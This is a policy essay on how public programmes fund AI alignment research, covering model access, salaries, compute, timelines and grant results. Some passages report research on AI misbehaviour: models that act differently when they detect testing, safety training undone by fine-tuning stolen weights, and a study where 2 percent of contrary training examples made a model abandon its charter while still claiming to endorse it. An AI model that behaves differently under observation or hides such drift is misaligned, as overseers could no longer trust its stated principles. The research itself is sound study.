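Researchers on government grants usually get much less access than the government's own staff. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" as a benefit of working there. It can offer recipients of Alignment Project grants cloud computing and API credits, which pay for use of the interfaces that companies sell to programmers. These credits support research, not just testing, but they alone don't give researchers access to anything an ordinary customer couldn't buy. The donor could also stop providing them, or retire a model halfway through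 a project.

The gap in access matters little to many of the project's researchers. Economists such as Bergemann and Morris can develop a theory without using a frontier model, and a physicist can test a new optimiser on small models trained for the purpose. But it matters a great deal to researchers studying whether a frontier model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answer.

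AISI could narrow the gap by running experiments for its grantees. Casper and colleagues describe a similar system in which outsiders develop tests on a mock version of a model, then submit them to be run on the real one. The AISI researchers who advise the projects could forward such requests if the agreements with the companies allowed it.

AI Forge is supposed to act as a broker between universities and companies. DARPA promises university researchers "access to frontier-scale compute and models", but doesn't specify in its guide what level of access they will get. The program's challenges need different levels. One is to explain failures in long tasks without seeing a model's internals, so an ordinary interface would do. Another is to find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision, which requires at least access to the model's activations. If the companies provide only credits, teams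 on the second challenge will have to use open models.

This access is for research, but researchers have no guarantee of keeping it. DARPA doesn't appear to have published what happens if a company withdraws a model or leaves the program.

### Legal power

The EU can demand access to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to check that the developer is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

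IAPP reported that before the powers took effect, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would use them to secure access to Mythos if needed. ENISA got Mythos 5 through negotiation a month after the powers began. The threat of a formal demand may have helped, but the Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 92 to obtain a model so far.

A company can cancel a voluntary agreement but not a legal power. After the Mythos 5.1 decision, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing.

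However, the EU's power is designed for enforcement and gives the Commission no general right to use a model for alignment research. A university scientist couldn't invoke it to try a new training method on Claude. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so models that a company uses only internally may not be covered. The US government could also forbid an American company to comply, as its June order on Mythos suggests. The company would then have to break either European or American rules.

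### Open models on public computers

Nobody can easily take back a model's weights once researchers have downloaded them. Researchers keep their copies even if the developer stops publishing new models or a government stops paying for computers.

The largest open models are too big for most university groups to run. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University with a $9 million NSF grant from 2024, keeps such models running on shared computers. Researchers send the service a short program that specifies which activations to record or change, and it runs the program on the model and returns the results. A student with a laptop can therefore switch off part of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and see what changes.

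The service is for research on open models, but a company could offer something similar for a closed one. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because outsiders could run almost any analysis without being able to copy the weights. They acknowledge that building an interface that is both flexible and secure enough is an unsolved research problem.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time on public machines. Its pilot chose its first 35 projects in May 2024, including some on the safety and security of language models. It placed 27 on NSF-funded systems and eight on Department of Energy systems. The US Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies contributing resources to the next round. Those companies could withdraw their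 contributions, but researchers could still study open models on the public machines.

### Training a public model

A public body that trains its own model doesn't need a company's permission and can see everything, including the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Only the governments and universities that fund such work can end it. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained a language model called Apertus on a national supercomputer and released it in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and checkpoints.

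The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and is well behind the frontier. Catching up would cost billions, but for some questions a weaker model with complete records is better than a stronger one without them. For example, researchers who want to know when a model begins to flatter people can test a series of checkpoints and look at what the model had just learned at each one. A frontier model's public interface gives them access only to the finished model.

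Several projects in the Alignment Project's learning theory program study the training process, so they would benefit from access to a model's training checkpoints and data as well as its weights. The open-source model that the EU-backed EUROPA consortium plans to build could provide this access on a larger scale if the consortium publishes all three.

### Security and secrecy

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to frontier models. Anyone who stole a model's weights could undo most of its safety training by training it on a small number of harmful examples. Partial access can also reveal more than it appears to, since an outsider might be able to reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal measurements.

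Casper and colleagues think developers could reduce these risks to about the level they already accept in common practices. Outsiders could work through a restricted interface or on computers at the company's offices, under the kind of confidentiality rules that bind financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on trade secrets, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

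*Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI, also recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation. But its argument is about testing, and a company may be less willing to accept the same risk for research that might produce nothing for years.

Some secrecy protects a company's profits more than it protects the public. Training data and methods reveal how a company got ahead of its rivals, but researchers need them to find out where misalignment comes from. Even if researchers could view this material only in a secure room, they could remember it and later join a competitor.

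Resolution expects strong security to become a condition of access. It thinks some of the best models will stay restricted for long periods and that companies may refuse to share them with organisations that can't protect them. This is one of its reasons for building a large organisation, where many projects can share the cost of security.

If Resolution is right, public programs that spread their money over dozens of small grants will struggle to get access to frontier models, because sixty university groups can't each build a facility secure enough for an unreleased model. A government institute could build one and invite its grantees to work there, much as visiting physicists use CERN's accelerators. This is a better argument for a central laboratory than the shared cost of computers, because universities can rent computers but can't pay a company to trust them with its model.

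Even a program with good security may not get access. Resolution warns that a company might be unable to share a model if the decision isn't the company's alone. The White House's September request affected even AISI, so a laboratory like the one Ho and colleagues proposed might also need the US government's consent, which it would be unlikely to get if it included China.

### How far results on open models carry over

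Most publicly funded alignment researchers will have to do most of their work on open models, but some of their results should apply to frontier models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, training methods developed on small models also worked on somewhat larger ones, though these were still far smaller than a frontier model.

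Other research needs abilities that weaker models lack. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of which name stands for which thing. GPT-4 did this easily, while open models with around 20 billion parameters struggled. The researcher doubted it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task.

Open models have improved enough for many alignment studies, as the best are now 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. But the problems that most worry alignment researchers may appear first in the newest models. A model has to be fairly capable to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, so a method that catches deception in an open model might miss it in a more capable one.

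Tools developed on open models are likely to transfer to frontier models better than measurements do. A team can use an open model to develop a way of finding hidden goals, then try it on a frontier model. But how often an open model deceives people is weak evidence of how often another company's model, trained differently, would do so.

Testing a finished tool on a frontier model requires much less access than developing the tool on one. After two years of work on open models, a team might need only a few weeks with a frontier model, or a company willing to run the team's code on the model for them. Companies would probably agree to this more readily than to permanent white-box access. Public funders could negotiate such trials for all their grantees at once, but neither the Alignment Project nor AI Forge appears to promise them.

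## Whether public programs can match the companies in people, compute and speed

Even a program with full access to a frontier model would need people to study it and computers to run it. Companies can offer researchers more money and more compute than governments do, and they don't have to hold a competition before starting a project.

### Pay

Frontier companies pay alignment researchers much more than governments and universities do. Most employers don't disclose actual pay, so advertised salaries are the best comparison. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* advertises a job training models to be honest and follow users' intentions. Anthropic advertised similar work in March 2026 in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed AISI's research posts in May, and UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertises a post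 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university safety group.

The table also includes two non-profits, FAR.AI and Resolution. FAR.AI's entry comes from its job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, and Resolution's pay scale comes from *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. Pounds are converted at about $1.34, the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* from October 2026.

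| Employer | Type | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | University | $124,200–$156,000 |
| AISI | Government institute | $87,000–$195,000 (£65,000–£145,000) |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit | $120,000–$190,000 |
| Resolution | Non-profit | $236,000–$930,000 |
| OpenAI | Frontier company | $250,000–$445,000, plus shares |
| Anthropic | Frontier company | $350,000–$500,000 |

AISI's pension narrows the gap a little. The institute contributes 28.97 percent of salary, worth at most £42,000 a year to someone at the top of the range. That person's salary and pension contribution would total about $251,000, almost the same as the bottom of OpenAI's range, excluding shares.

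AISI pays well by the standards of British public research. Its *Research Manager* (2025) lists a salary of £105,000 to £115,000 for a manager on the institute's alignment team. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered about £45,500 to £51,200 for a 12-month post in scientific software.

Resolution's pay scale is wide because it covers everyone from researchers who can complete a well-defined project to the most senior staff. Those researchers usually start on $236,000 or $346,000. Even the lowest grade in Berkeley pays about a fifth more than the top of AISI's range. Remote staff earn less, starting at $141,000 according to *Research Engineer* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. Resolution says it pays well above non-profit and academic norms but won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

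Low public salaries make grant money go further. The average Alignment Project grant, about £450,000 ($604,000), would pay a Berkeley research scientist for more than four years, before overheads, and an Anthropic researcher in the middle of the advertised salary range for 17 months. A program that funds existing university professors mostly avoids competing with companies on salary, because many of them don't want to move to a company.

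Universities used to have little competition for philosophers, but that may be changing. Resolution is hiring philosophers on the scale above to work on questions such as what honesty means for a model, and it will consider people new to alignment if they can explain why they are switching.

### Where the researchers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public count, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. It put 50 of them at AISI, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The university groups on its list add up to roughly 130, and most of the others worked at non-profits and small companies. AISI had the largest team, but the count lists it under evaluations, so many of its 50 people probably tested models.

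The company figures are probably too low. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made "an intuitive guess". One reader said DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another suspected the true total for the field was 50 to 100 percent higher.

Olson (2026) gave a more recent estimate in a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their workforce. The summary lists about 200 of them at OpenAI, more than thirteen times the figure in the 2025 count.

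Hiring is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The 2025 count was meant to include only teams that work full time on technical safety research, while the second estimate does not define "safety" and may include people who moderate content or write policy. Neither count separates alignment from the rest of safety, so outsiders don't know how many alignment researchers each company has, though the companies could easily publish the number.

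The companies have far more staff to draw on than public programs do. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic* (2026). AISI has a little over 100 technical staff.

Researchers have moved both into and out of the companies. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI at the end of 2023, and others joined AISI from OpenAI. Joe Carlsmith moved from philanthropy to Anthropic. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February. These are individual cases, and nobody appears to publish totals for such moves.

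Irving's *Reflections on AISI* shows what a government can offer instead of money. Within days of arriving, Irving was helping with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Irving also found that AISI gained more freedom from ordinary government procedure as it produced results. But these attractions did not stop the alignment team from leaving.

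### Taking staff from the companies

Ho and colleagues worried that an international AI Safety Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence the most capable models directly. The harm would depend partly on which headcount is right. Losing five people would be serious if OpenAI has 15 working on technical safety, but it could probably spare five if it has 200. The larger headcount would also make Irving's argument that one more researcher adds little to a company more convincing.

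A large public project would have to take many of its researchers from existing teams. The field has been growing by about 21 percent a year, so a field of 600 would gain around 280 people in two years, and Resolution alone aims to have 40 to 80 staff within that time. A central laboratory that tried to hire 300 alignment researchers in two years would need more people than the whole field is likely to gain.

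Supporters can reply that a public project would train new researchers instead of competing for existing ones. This is a good argument in the long run, and grant programs can already make some difference. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants brought one more person into the field full time, the field would grow by a tenth. However, new researchers need experienced people to supervise them. Resolution thinks the shortage of people who can lead a new team is one of the main obstacles to spending more money well, and it is looking for ideas on how the field could create more posts for young researchers with their own plans.

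A public program could fill that gap by paying for postdoctoral posts and senior researchers' supervision time. The Alignment Project doesn't pay for training, so it is a less useful answer to Ho and colleagues than it could have been.

### Compute

Amazon's cloud credits for the Alignment Project are worth up to about $6.7 million. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for an advanced chip, the credits would buy about 2.2 million chip-hours. A company with a cluster of 100,000 chips could use that much in 22 hours. Divided equally among 60 projects, the credits would give each team about four chips for a year.

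Four chips are plenty for some alignment research. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, each attempt to improve a small model took about half an hour on one chip, so a team with four could make more than 70,000 attempts in a year. Proofs about debate, economic models of delegation, and experiments in which people play AI systems need hardly any compute. Interpretability research on small models also needs little compute.

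Public programs cannot do some other kinds of alignment research. OpenAI wants its alignment researchers to study how methods hold up as models become more capable, train on more data and work on longer tasks. Doing this properly requires training or fine-tuning a series of models, including very large ones. A university can do this for the smaller models but not for the largest, which only a frontier company can train or fine-tune.

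Public research computers help with mid-sized work, such as fine-tuning a large open model. But the 2025 budget for one of the EU's AI factories would buy only about a twentieth of the chips in a large company cluster, and alignment researchers have to share such machines with the other sciences. In August 2026 NSF announced state and regional hubs to give American researchers and students more computing time. According to *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026), Britain has accepted that it can't beat the technology companies by spending more on compute.

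Theory is cheap for governments to fund now, but automation could change that. At $4 an hour, the price in Anthropic's experiment, running one AI agent continuously for a year would cost about $35,000. An average Alignment Project grant could cover 17 agents for a year if the team spent it on nothing else. Running 1,000 would cost $35 million, nearly the program's whole budget. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, and before its first grant it was preparing to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if the approach works.

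The companies could reduce this cost by giving researchers free use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic will do this for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, supplying up to £200 million in model credits, according to HM Treasury. The maximum is more than seven times the Alignment Project's total funding. Credits probably cost a company less than their list price, so a similar offer for alignment research seems realistic, though it would make researchers more dependent on the companies.

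### Money

| Funding | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | $36 million (£27 million) | One-off, for projects of up to two years | Alignment research and AI control |
| Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving | Up to $160 million, of which $108 million is firm | One-off | Alignment research |
| AISI's additional funding | $161 million (£120 million) | Not stated | Testing, research and technical standards |
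| AISI's regular budget | $89 million (£66 million) | Each year | All of AISI's work |
| AI Forge, estimated from its project cap | $7.5–15 million | Each year | Alignment research, AI control and security |

The totals are easy to misread because some are annual and others aren't. The stated total of Resolution's grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's. But the Alignment Project will spend about $18 million a year if its money lasts two years, and Resolution will spend about $27 million a year if the firm part of its grant lasts four. AISI's additional £120 million would nearly triple its annual budget if spent in one year, but would raise it by about 60 percent if spread over three.

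The $160 million for Resolution will fund more alignment research than the $161 million for AISI, because Resolution will spend nearly all of its grant on alignment, while AISI has many other subjects to cover. Even so, a fifth of AISI's additional money would nearly match the Alignment Project's funding.

No frontier company appears to publish what it spends on alignment. The only company contribution with a published cash value is the £5.6 million ($7.5 million) that UK AISI says OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, and that money went to outside researchers.

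At an average salary of $400,000, the 85 people in the 2025 count at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would cost roughly $34 million a year, and Olson's 373 safety staff would cost about $149 million. The true figure for alignment could be outside this range, and it would be much higher with shares and compute. Even at the low estimate, the three companies spend about as much on these salaries in one year as the Alignment Project awarded in its only round.

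Governments could afford to match these sums. The low estimate is about a fifth of AISI's additional £120 million. Matching the companies' compute would be much harder, and compute may be a large part of the cost of alignment research at a frontier company.

### From decision to results

The British and American programs began a week apart in July 2025. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* gives September 10 as the British program's application deadline.

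| Stage | Alignment Project | AI Forge | Resolution's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2025 | July 2025 | First conversation, about six weeks before confirmation |
| Applications | Closed September 2025 | First information request June 2026; first cycle closed by late August | Direct talks with the funder |
| Award | February 2026 | None announced by early December 2026 | Announced July 2026 |
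| Results | Late 2026 to early 2028 | Early 2028, if one-year projects start in early 2027 | No fixed date; full staffing planned for mid-2028 |

AISI took about seven months from launch to awards, which is respectable for a government. NSF took eight months to announce the first awards from its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023. AISI also had hundreds of applications to assess. Coefficient Giving took six weeks, but it was considering a single proposal from researchers with well-known records.

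AI Forge has been much slower. The government took more than ten months to get from one sentence in a policy document to a request for information. It spent some of that time on a research agenda that now only needs revising, so later cycles should be faster. But if the first projects start in early 2027, the first results will come about two and a half years after the policy.

Research can start slowly even when funding arrives quickly. Resolution received its money within weeks of launching, but in September 2026 it was still hiring a philosophy team whose research agenda was unfinished. It may not reach its planned size until mid-2028, a few months after the last of the Alignment Project's two-year grants should end. Professors with grants can start sooner because they already have offices, colleagues and often students.

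Resolution argues that researchers in one large organisation will learn from each other faster. For example, theorists may prove that debate would make a model honest if training reached a certain result, while specialists in learning theory work out whether training can reach it. Separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months will do so six times in three years, while colleagues in the same building could do so six times in a week. This is one of the better arguments for a central laboratory, though frequent workshops and shared online notes would give grantees some of the same benefit at little cost.

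### How much time is left

Whether these delays matter depends on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts range from a few years to several decades. According to Resolution, AI far more capable than people could arrive within the next few years, which is near the short end of that range.

If such a system arrived at the end of 2028, the Alignment Project's current grants would finish in time, but companies would have less than a year to adopt the results of the longest ones. If a second round opened in January 2027 and AISI kept to the same timetable, it would announce awards around August. One-year projects would then finish a few months before the system arrived, but two-year projects would finish too late. AI Forge's first projects would barely finish in time.

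A new central laboratory would help little on that schedule. The European blueprint gave program directors five to seven years, and a laboratory created by treaty might not hire a researcher for years. A doctoral student who started in 2027 would probably still be writing a thesis. Taking researchers from the companies would also do the most harm under this forecast, because the field would have only about 1,100 people by the end of 2028 at its recent growth rate.

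Under a short forecast, governments would therefore do best to invest in teams that already exist. A government could give AISI and established university groups more money for compute and AI agents, and renew successful grants without a new competition. It could also require the companies to move staff and compute to alignment, since they have the models and could act within weeks. The companies may do most of the alignment research in this scenario regardless of what governments fund.

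If transformative AI arrived in 2040, governments would have time to train new people, build a central laboratory and wait for theorists to produce proofs that apply to real systems. If the field kept growing at 21 percent a year, it would have more than 10,000 people by then, although growth that fast rarely lasts so long. A few hundred researchers leaving the companies in the 2020s would hardly matter. Universities' low salaries would become an advantage, because the same money would support many more researchers. Governments would also have less reason to buy a lot of compute now, since AI chips last only about four years.

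The number of people the field needs is also uncertain. In comments on the 2025 count, its author suggested that a few thousand might be enough, comparing the field with projects such as the Human Genome Project and using figures from ChatGPT. One reader replied that having too few researchers would be much worse than having too many. If the right number is 3,000, the field would reach it in about 2034 at its recent rate, which is too late for the short forecast but well before the long one.

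A government that doesn't know which forecast is right can still avoid mistakes that would do harm under both. The gap after the Alignment Project's first round is one of them. Britain has lost a year of research if time is short, and it may lose newcomers who were just beginning to learn the subject if time is long. A smaller fund that accepted proposals all year and could renew its best grants would work better in either case.

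## Whether public money produces research that would not otherwise be done

Even with good people, fast computers and access to frontier models, a public program can achieve little if its researchers would have done the same work without it. If a government funds ten projects and four would have gone ahead anyway, the program's additionality (the share of projects that the funding made possible) is 60 percent.

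A grant program spends more for each project it adds when some of the projects it funds would have happened anyway. If half of the Alignment Project's teams would have gone ahead without a grant, the program paid about £900,000 for each project it added, twice the average grant. The true cost would be somewhat lower if the money helped some of the other teams start sooner or do more, as it may have.

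Choosing the strongest applicants can make the problem worse. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell points out that a program that supports only the best projects may pay for ones that private investors would have backed. The Alignment Project funded about one application in 13, and the applicants who can win such a contest are also the most likely to have other offers.

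### How to measure it

Nobody can observe what grant recipients would have done without the money, and asking them is unreliable. According to UK AISI, applicants to the Alignment Project had to justify why their organisation needed the project's help, but these justifications are weak evidence because any applicant can write one.

A better method is to follow the applicants who narrowly missed out. They resemble the applicants who narrowly won, so what they do without the grant is a fair guide to what the winners would have done. If all the funded projects go ahead, then:

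additionality ≈ 1 − (share of narrowly rejected projects that went ahead anyway)

The 41 shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project turned down can serve as a comparison group. If, for example, 20 of those teams found money elsewhere and did the work, the estimated share of research that would not be done without the program's money would be 51 percent. With so few projects, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 67 percent.

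The comparison would also be somewhat biased, because AISI probably turned down the weaker proposals, which would have struggled to find money anywhere. This would make the program look more useful than it was. AISI could reduce the bias by using the reviewers' scores to compare only the proposals closest to the funding cutoff, though that would leave even fewer proposals to compare. There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because AISI's experts spent weeks improving all 101 shortlisted proposals and may have helped some of the rejected teams win money elsewhere.

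Counting newcomers would suit a program that wants to bring people into the field. UK AISI already has much of the data, because it asked each applicant for up to five relevant publications or other results and a link to a research profile. It could check how many winners had never worked on alignment before their grant, and how many were still working on it two years after the grant ended. It would need to check the rejected applicants too, because the field was already growing by about a fifth each year.

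AISI doesn't appear to have planned either comparison. Winners must each submit a final report, and an impact assessment if AISI asks for one, but the rules don't mention tracking rejected applicants. NSF hasn't published an assessment of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and AI Forge has no announced winners to compare.

### Evidence from medicine and energy

Economists have used near misses to study much larger programs. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examined the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Reviewers score each application, and each institute funds its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the funding cutoff are much alike. In some years, a research area happens to have more of its borderline applications above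 the cutoff than below it, so it receives more money than expected.

Azoulay and colleagues compared these windfalls with later patents by drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. They counted all company patents in related areas, including those that didn't build directly on NIH research, so the total would have been lower if companies had cut their own research because the government was paying for it. About half of the additional patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for.

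*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) examines grants to small energy firms, using data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. Department officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set the number of awards. A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners.

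A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's patents, weighted by later patent citations, by about 250 percent and its staff by about 19 percent. Howell had earlier found in *Financing Innovation* (2017) that such a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital. A broader study by Santoleri and colleagues suggests that the gains come from the money itself, because firms that received only an official mark of quality did no better afterwards.

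The grants Howell studied helped young firms and those short of cash the most. The effect on patents shrank by 20 percent with each award a firm had already won. In the NBER review, Howell concludes that larger firms with many awards seem to use the grants in place of private investment. The second-stage grants, worth up to $1 million, achieved much less per dollar. Almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for one, and many of those had already raised venture capital, so the larger grants often went to firms with fewer prospects.

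These comparisons miss any benefit to people who never applied. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured that benefit for the same department's small-business grants. Some American states add their own money when a local firm wins a federal grant, so firms working on similar technology receive different amounts depending on their state. Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of the department's funding calls to patent categories, as the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* explains, and looked for additional patents in those categories. For every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three more. About 60 percent of these spillovers stayed in the United States.

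The results for individual scientists are less encouraging. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for NIH funding from 1980 to 2000. A standard research grant led to about one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent. Postdoctoral fellowships increased publications by about 20 percent. They suggest that many scientists who are denied an NIH grant find funding elsewhere.

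### What carries over to alignment

Patents are a poor measure of success for alignment research. An alignment method is most valuable if every developer can use it, and theoretical results such as a proof about debate are unlikely to be patented. Papers are easy to count, but a team can split one result into three papers. Funders could instead give experienced researchers anonymized papers by both funded and rejected applicants and ask which ones would change how they train or test a model. The answers would be subjective, but they would be closer to what the funders want to know.

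The Alignment Project is also too small for most of these statistical methods. At the rate Azoulay and colleagues found, its $36 million would produce about ten patents over many years, even in medicine. A difference of that size would be hard to tell from chance.

The findings about who benefits are more likely to apply to alignment research than the numbers are. Public money made the most difference to people with few other sources of funding, and alignment researchers had few in 2025. A complexity theorist whom AISI rejected would have had trouble finding another funder for the same project, so much of the research that newcomers from other fields did with public money probably would not have been done otherwise.

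AISI's funding probably made less difference to whether well-known groups did their research. LawZero, which has since secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, would probably have built Scientist AI without AISI's help, although perhaps later and still with public money.

Public money will also make less difference as philanthropists spend more. But Coefficient's grant to Resolution pays mostly for Resolution's own staff, so it does little for rejected applicants. If donors start funding many small university projects, governments could add more by paying for what donors neglect, such as doctoral training or public computing resources.

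Training new researchers is expensive. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, counted doctoral dissertations on energy technologies from 1980 to 2020. Congress often gives a technology more or less than the Department of Energy requests, and they estimated the effect of funding using the part of that difference that politics and past patterns didn't predict. In their preliminary results, a 10 percent increase in accumulated funding produced 2 to 4 percent more dissertations, and each additional dissertation cost $3–6 million.

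At that price, the Alignment Project's whole budget would add between 6 and 12 new PhDs. It might add more if it were aimed at funding PhDs, since much of the energy funding goes to companies and government laboratories. But under UK AISI's rules, its grants aren't intended to cover a full four-year PhD.

### What the grants have produced so far

The Alignment Project's teams received their awards less than ten months ago, but some results have appeared. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) credit both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving for support in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They tested a method that several research groups have proposed for giving models good values. The developer trains a model on many documents about how it should behave before teaching it to answer users, in the hope that the model will absorb general principles and apply them in situations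 that its later training doesn't cover.

The researchers invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships. They gave one version of the model documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when this costs more. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

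The researchers repeated the training but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, to ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have noticed nothing wrong.

Another experiment tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about. The charter had seven clauses, and the final training gave examples of just five. For the other two, reading the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a model obeying them. This is a serious weakness because developers want the method for the situations they can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues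 conclude that the public evidence doesn't justify confidence that the method can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful systems.

A company has little reason to publish a paper showing that a promising training method is fragile, so this is the kind of work a public program should fund. But Coefficient might have paid for all of it, so the public money may not have been necessary. Baines and colleagues don't report that any company has changed its training because of their results. They also warn that companies may use the method differently, and outsiders would struggle to find out, because companies keep much of their training secret.

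The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris received a grant to apply mechanism design to AI. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) already cites a 2026 paper by Bergemann and colleagues on how to encourage honesty and obedience in agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. The paper's subject closely matches the grant's. Before the program started, established economists had little professional reason to choose AI alignment as an application, though they might have written such a paper anyway.

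The older programs are harder to judge. The first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects began around the end of 2023, so many should have published by now, but much of the program's money went to research on robots and vehicles. ARIA dropped its plan for specialised mathematical AI, and so at least avoided paying for work that companies were already doing.

### Old research under a new name

When a government funds alignment research, researchers can apply for the money by adding the word "alignment" to descriptions of work they were already doing. Something similar happened when American states gave tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. The number of angel investments rose by about 18 percent, but Howell and four colleagues found no increase in new technology firms or jobs. This was partly because company insiders and founders' relatives started calling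 their usual investments "angel" investments.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how researchers respond when NIH offers money for particular topics, and found that it took a lot of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. A topic's similarity to the scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the size of the award. A call for alignment research will therefore mostly attract people who already work on something close to it.

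AISI divided alignment into questions for specialists and expected a complexity theorist to go on doing complexity theory, but it asked for more than incremental improvements to existing work. Myers also offers some support for targeted funding, since the scientists who pursue it may be productive enough to justify the added cost.

The Stanford project on optimisers shows how a single grant can fund both research that might have been done anyway and research that was less likely to be. Silverstein and De Luca had already developed their training method, and even without the grant, they or a company might have tested whether it trains models faster. They had less reason to test whether it steers a model away from misaligned solutions. Companies have their own reasons to pay for alignment research that also makes AI products more capable, as this project could.

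A funder could prevent relabelling by specifying exactly what it wants, but this may do more harm than good. The US Air Force runs narrow competitions on specific topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, and open ones in which firms can propose anything useful. Howell and three colleagues found that winning an open competition made a firm's technology more likely to enter military use, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. The open competitions also attracted firms with less experience of defence contracts. AISI accepted good ideas from outside its list of priorities. AI Forge requires each team to choose one of its listed challenges, though these are far broader than the Air Force's paint topic.

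### Company money in a public program

The companies that help fund the Alignment Project could favour research that suits them. OpenAI, which supplied about a fifth of the money, denies influencing the choice of projects, but the rules would allow it to do so because each funder may score applications by its own criteria.

The rules on publishing are also loose. UK AISI decides on restrictions case by case, depending on the funder, and tells applicants to check with that funder before releasing results. Companies that receive venture capital through the program give up equity and may have to keep commercial information private.

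Howell and four colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell. Those researchers became twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent, but about half as likely to start a technology company. They also published less, with the largest drop in basic and highly cited research. These changes occurred partly because the researchers turned to private funders, whose contracts often gave the funder control of the results.

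There is little sign so far that company money has distorted the Alignment Project. The program limits this risk because researchers own what they produce and company money adds to government money instead of replacing it. AISI published its research priorities more than six months before OpenAI and Microsoft joined, and it went on to fund a lot of theory that the companies mostly neglect.

Companies could also influence research less directly. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* argues that their fellowships and access programs encourage outside researchers to work within the companies' existing approaches. AISI may also hesitate to fund a project that embarrasses a company whose models and donations it needs. AISI could reassure outsiders by publishing which funder paid for each project and guaranteeing every grantee the right to publish, except for dangerous information.

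In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost warned Britain against depending too heavily on foreign technology companies. Boost runs Civo, a British cloud company that competes with Amazon and Microsoft.

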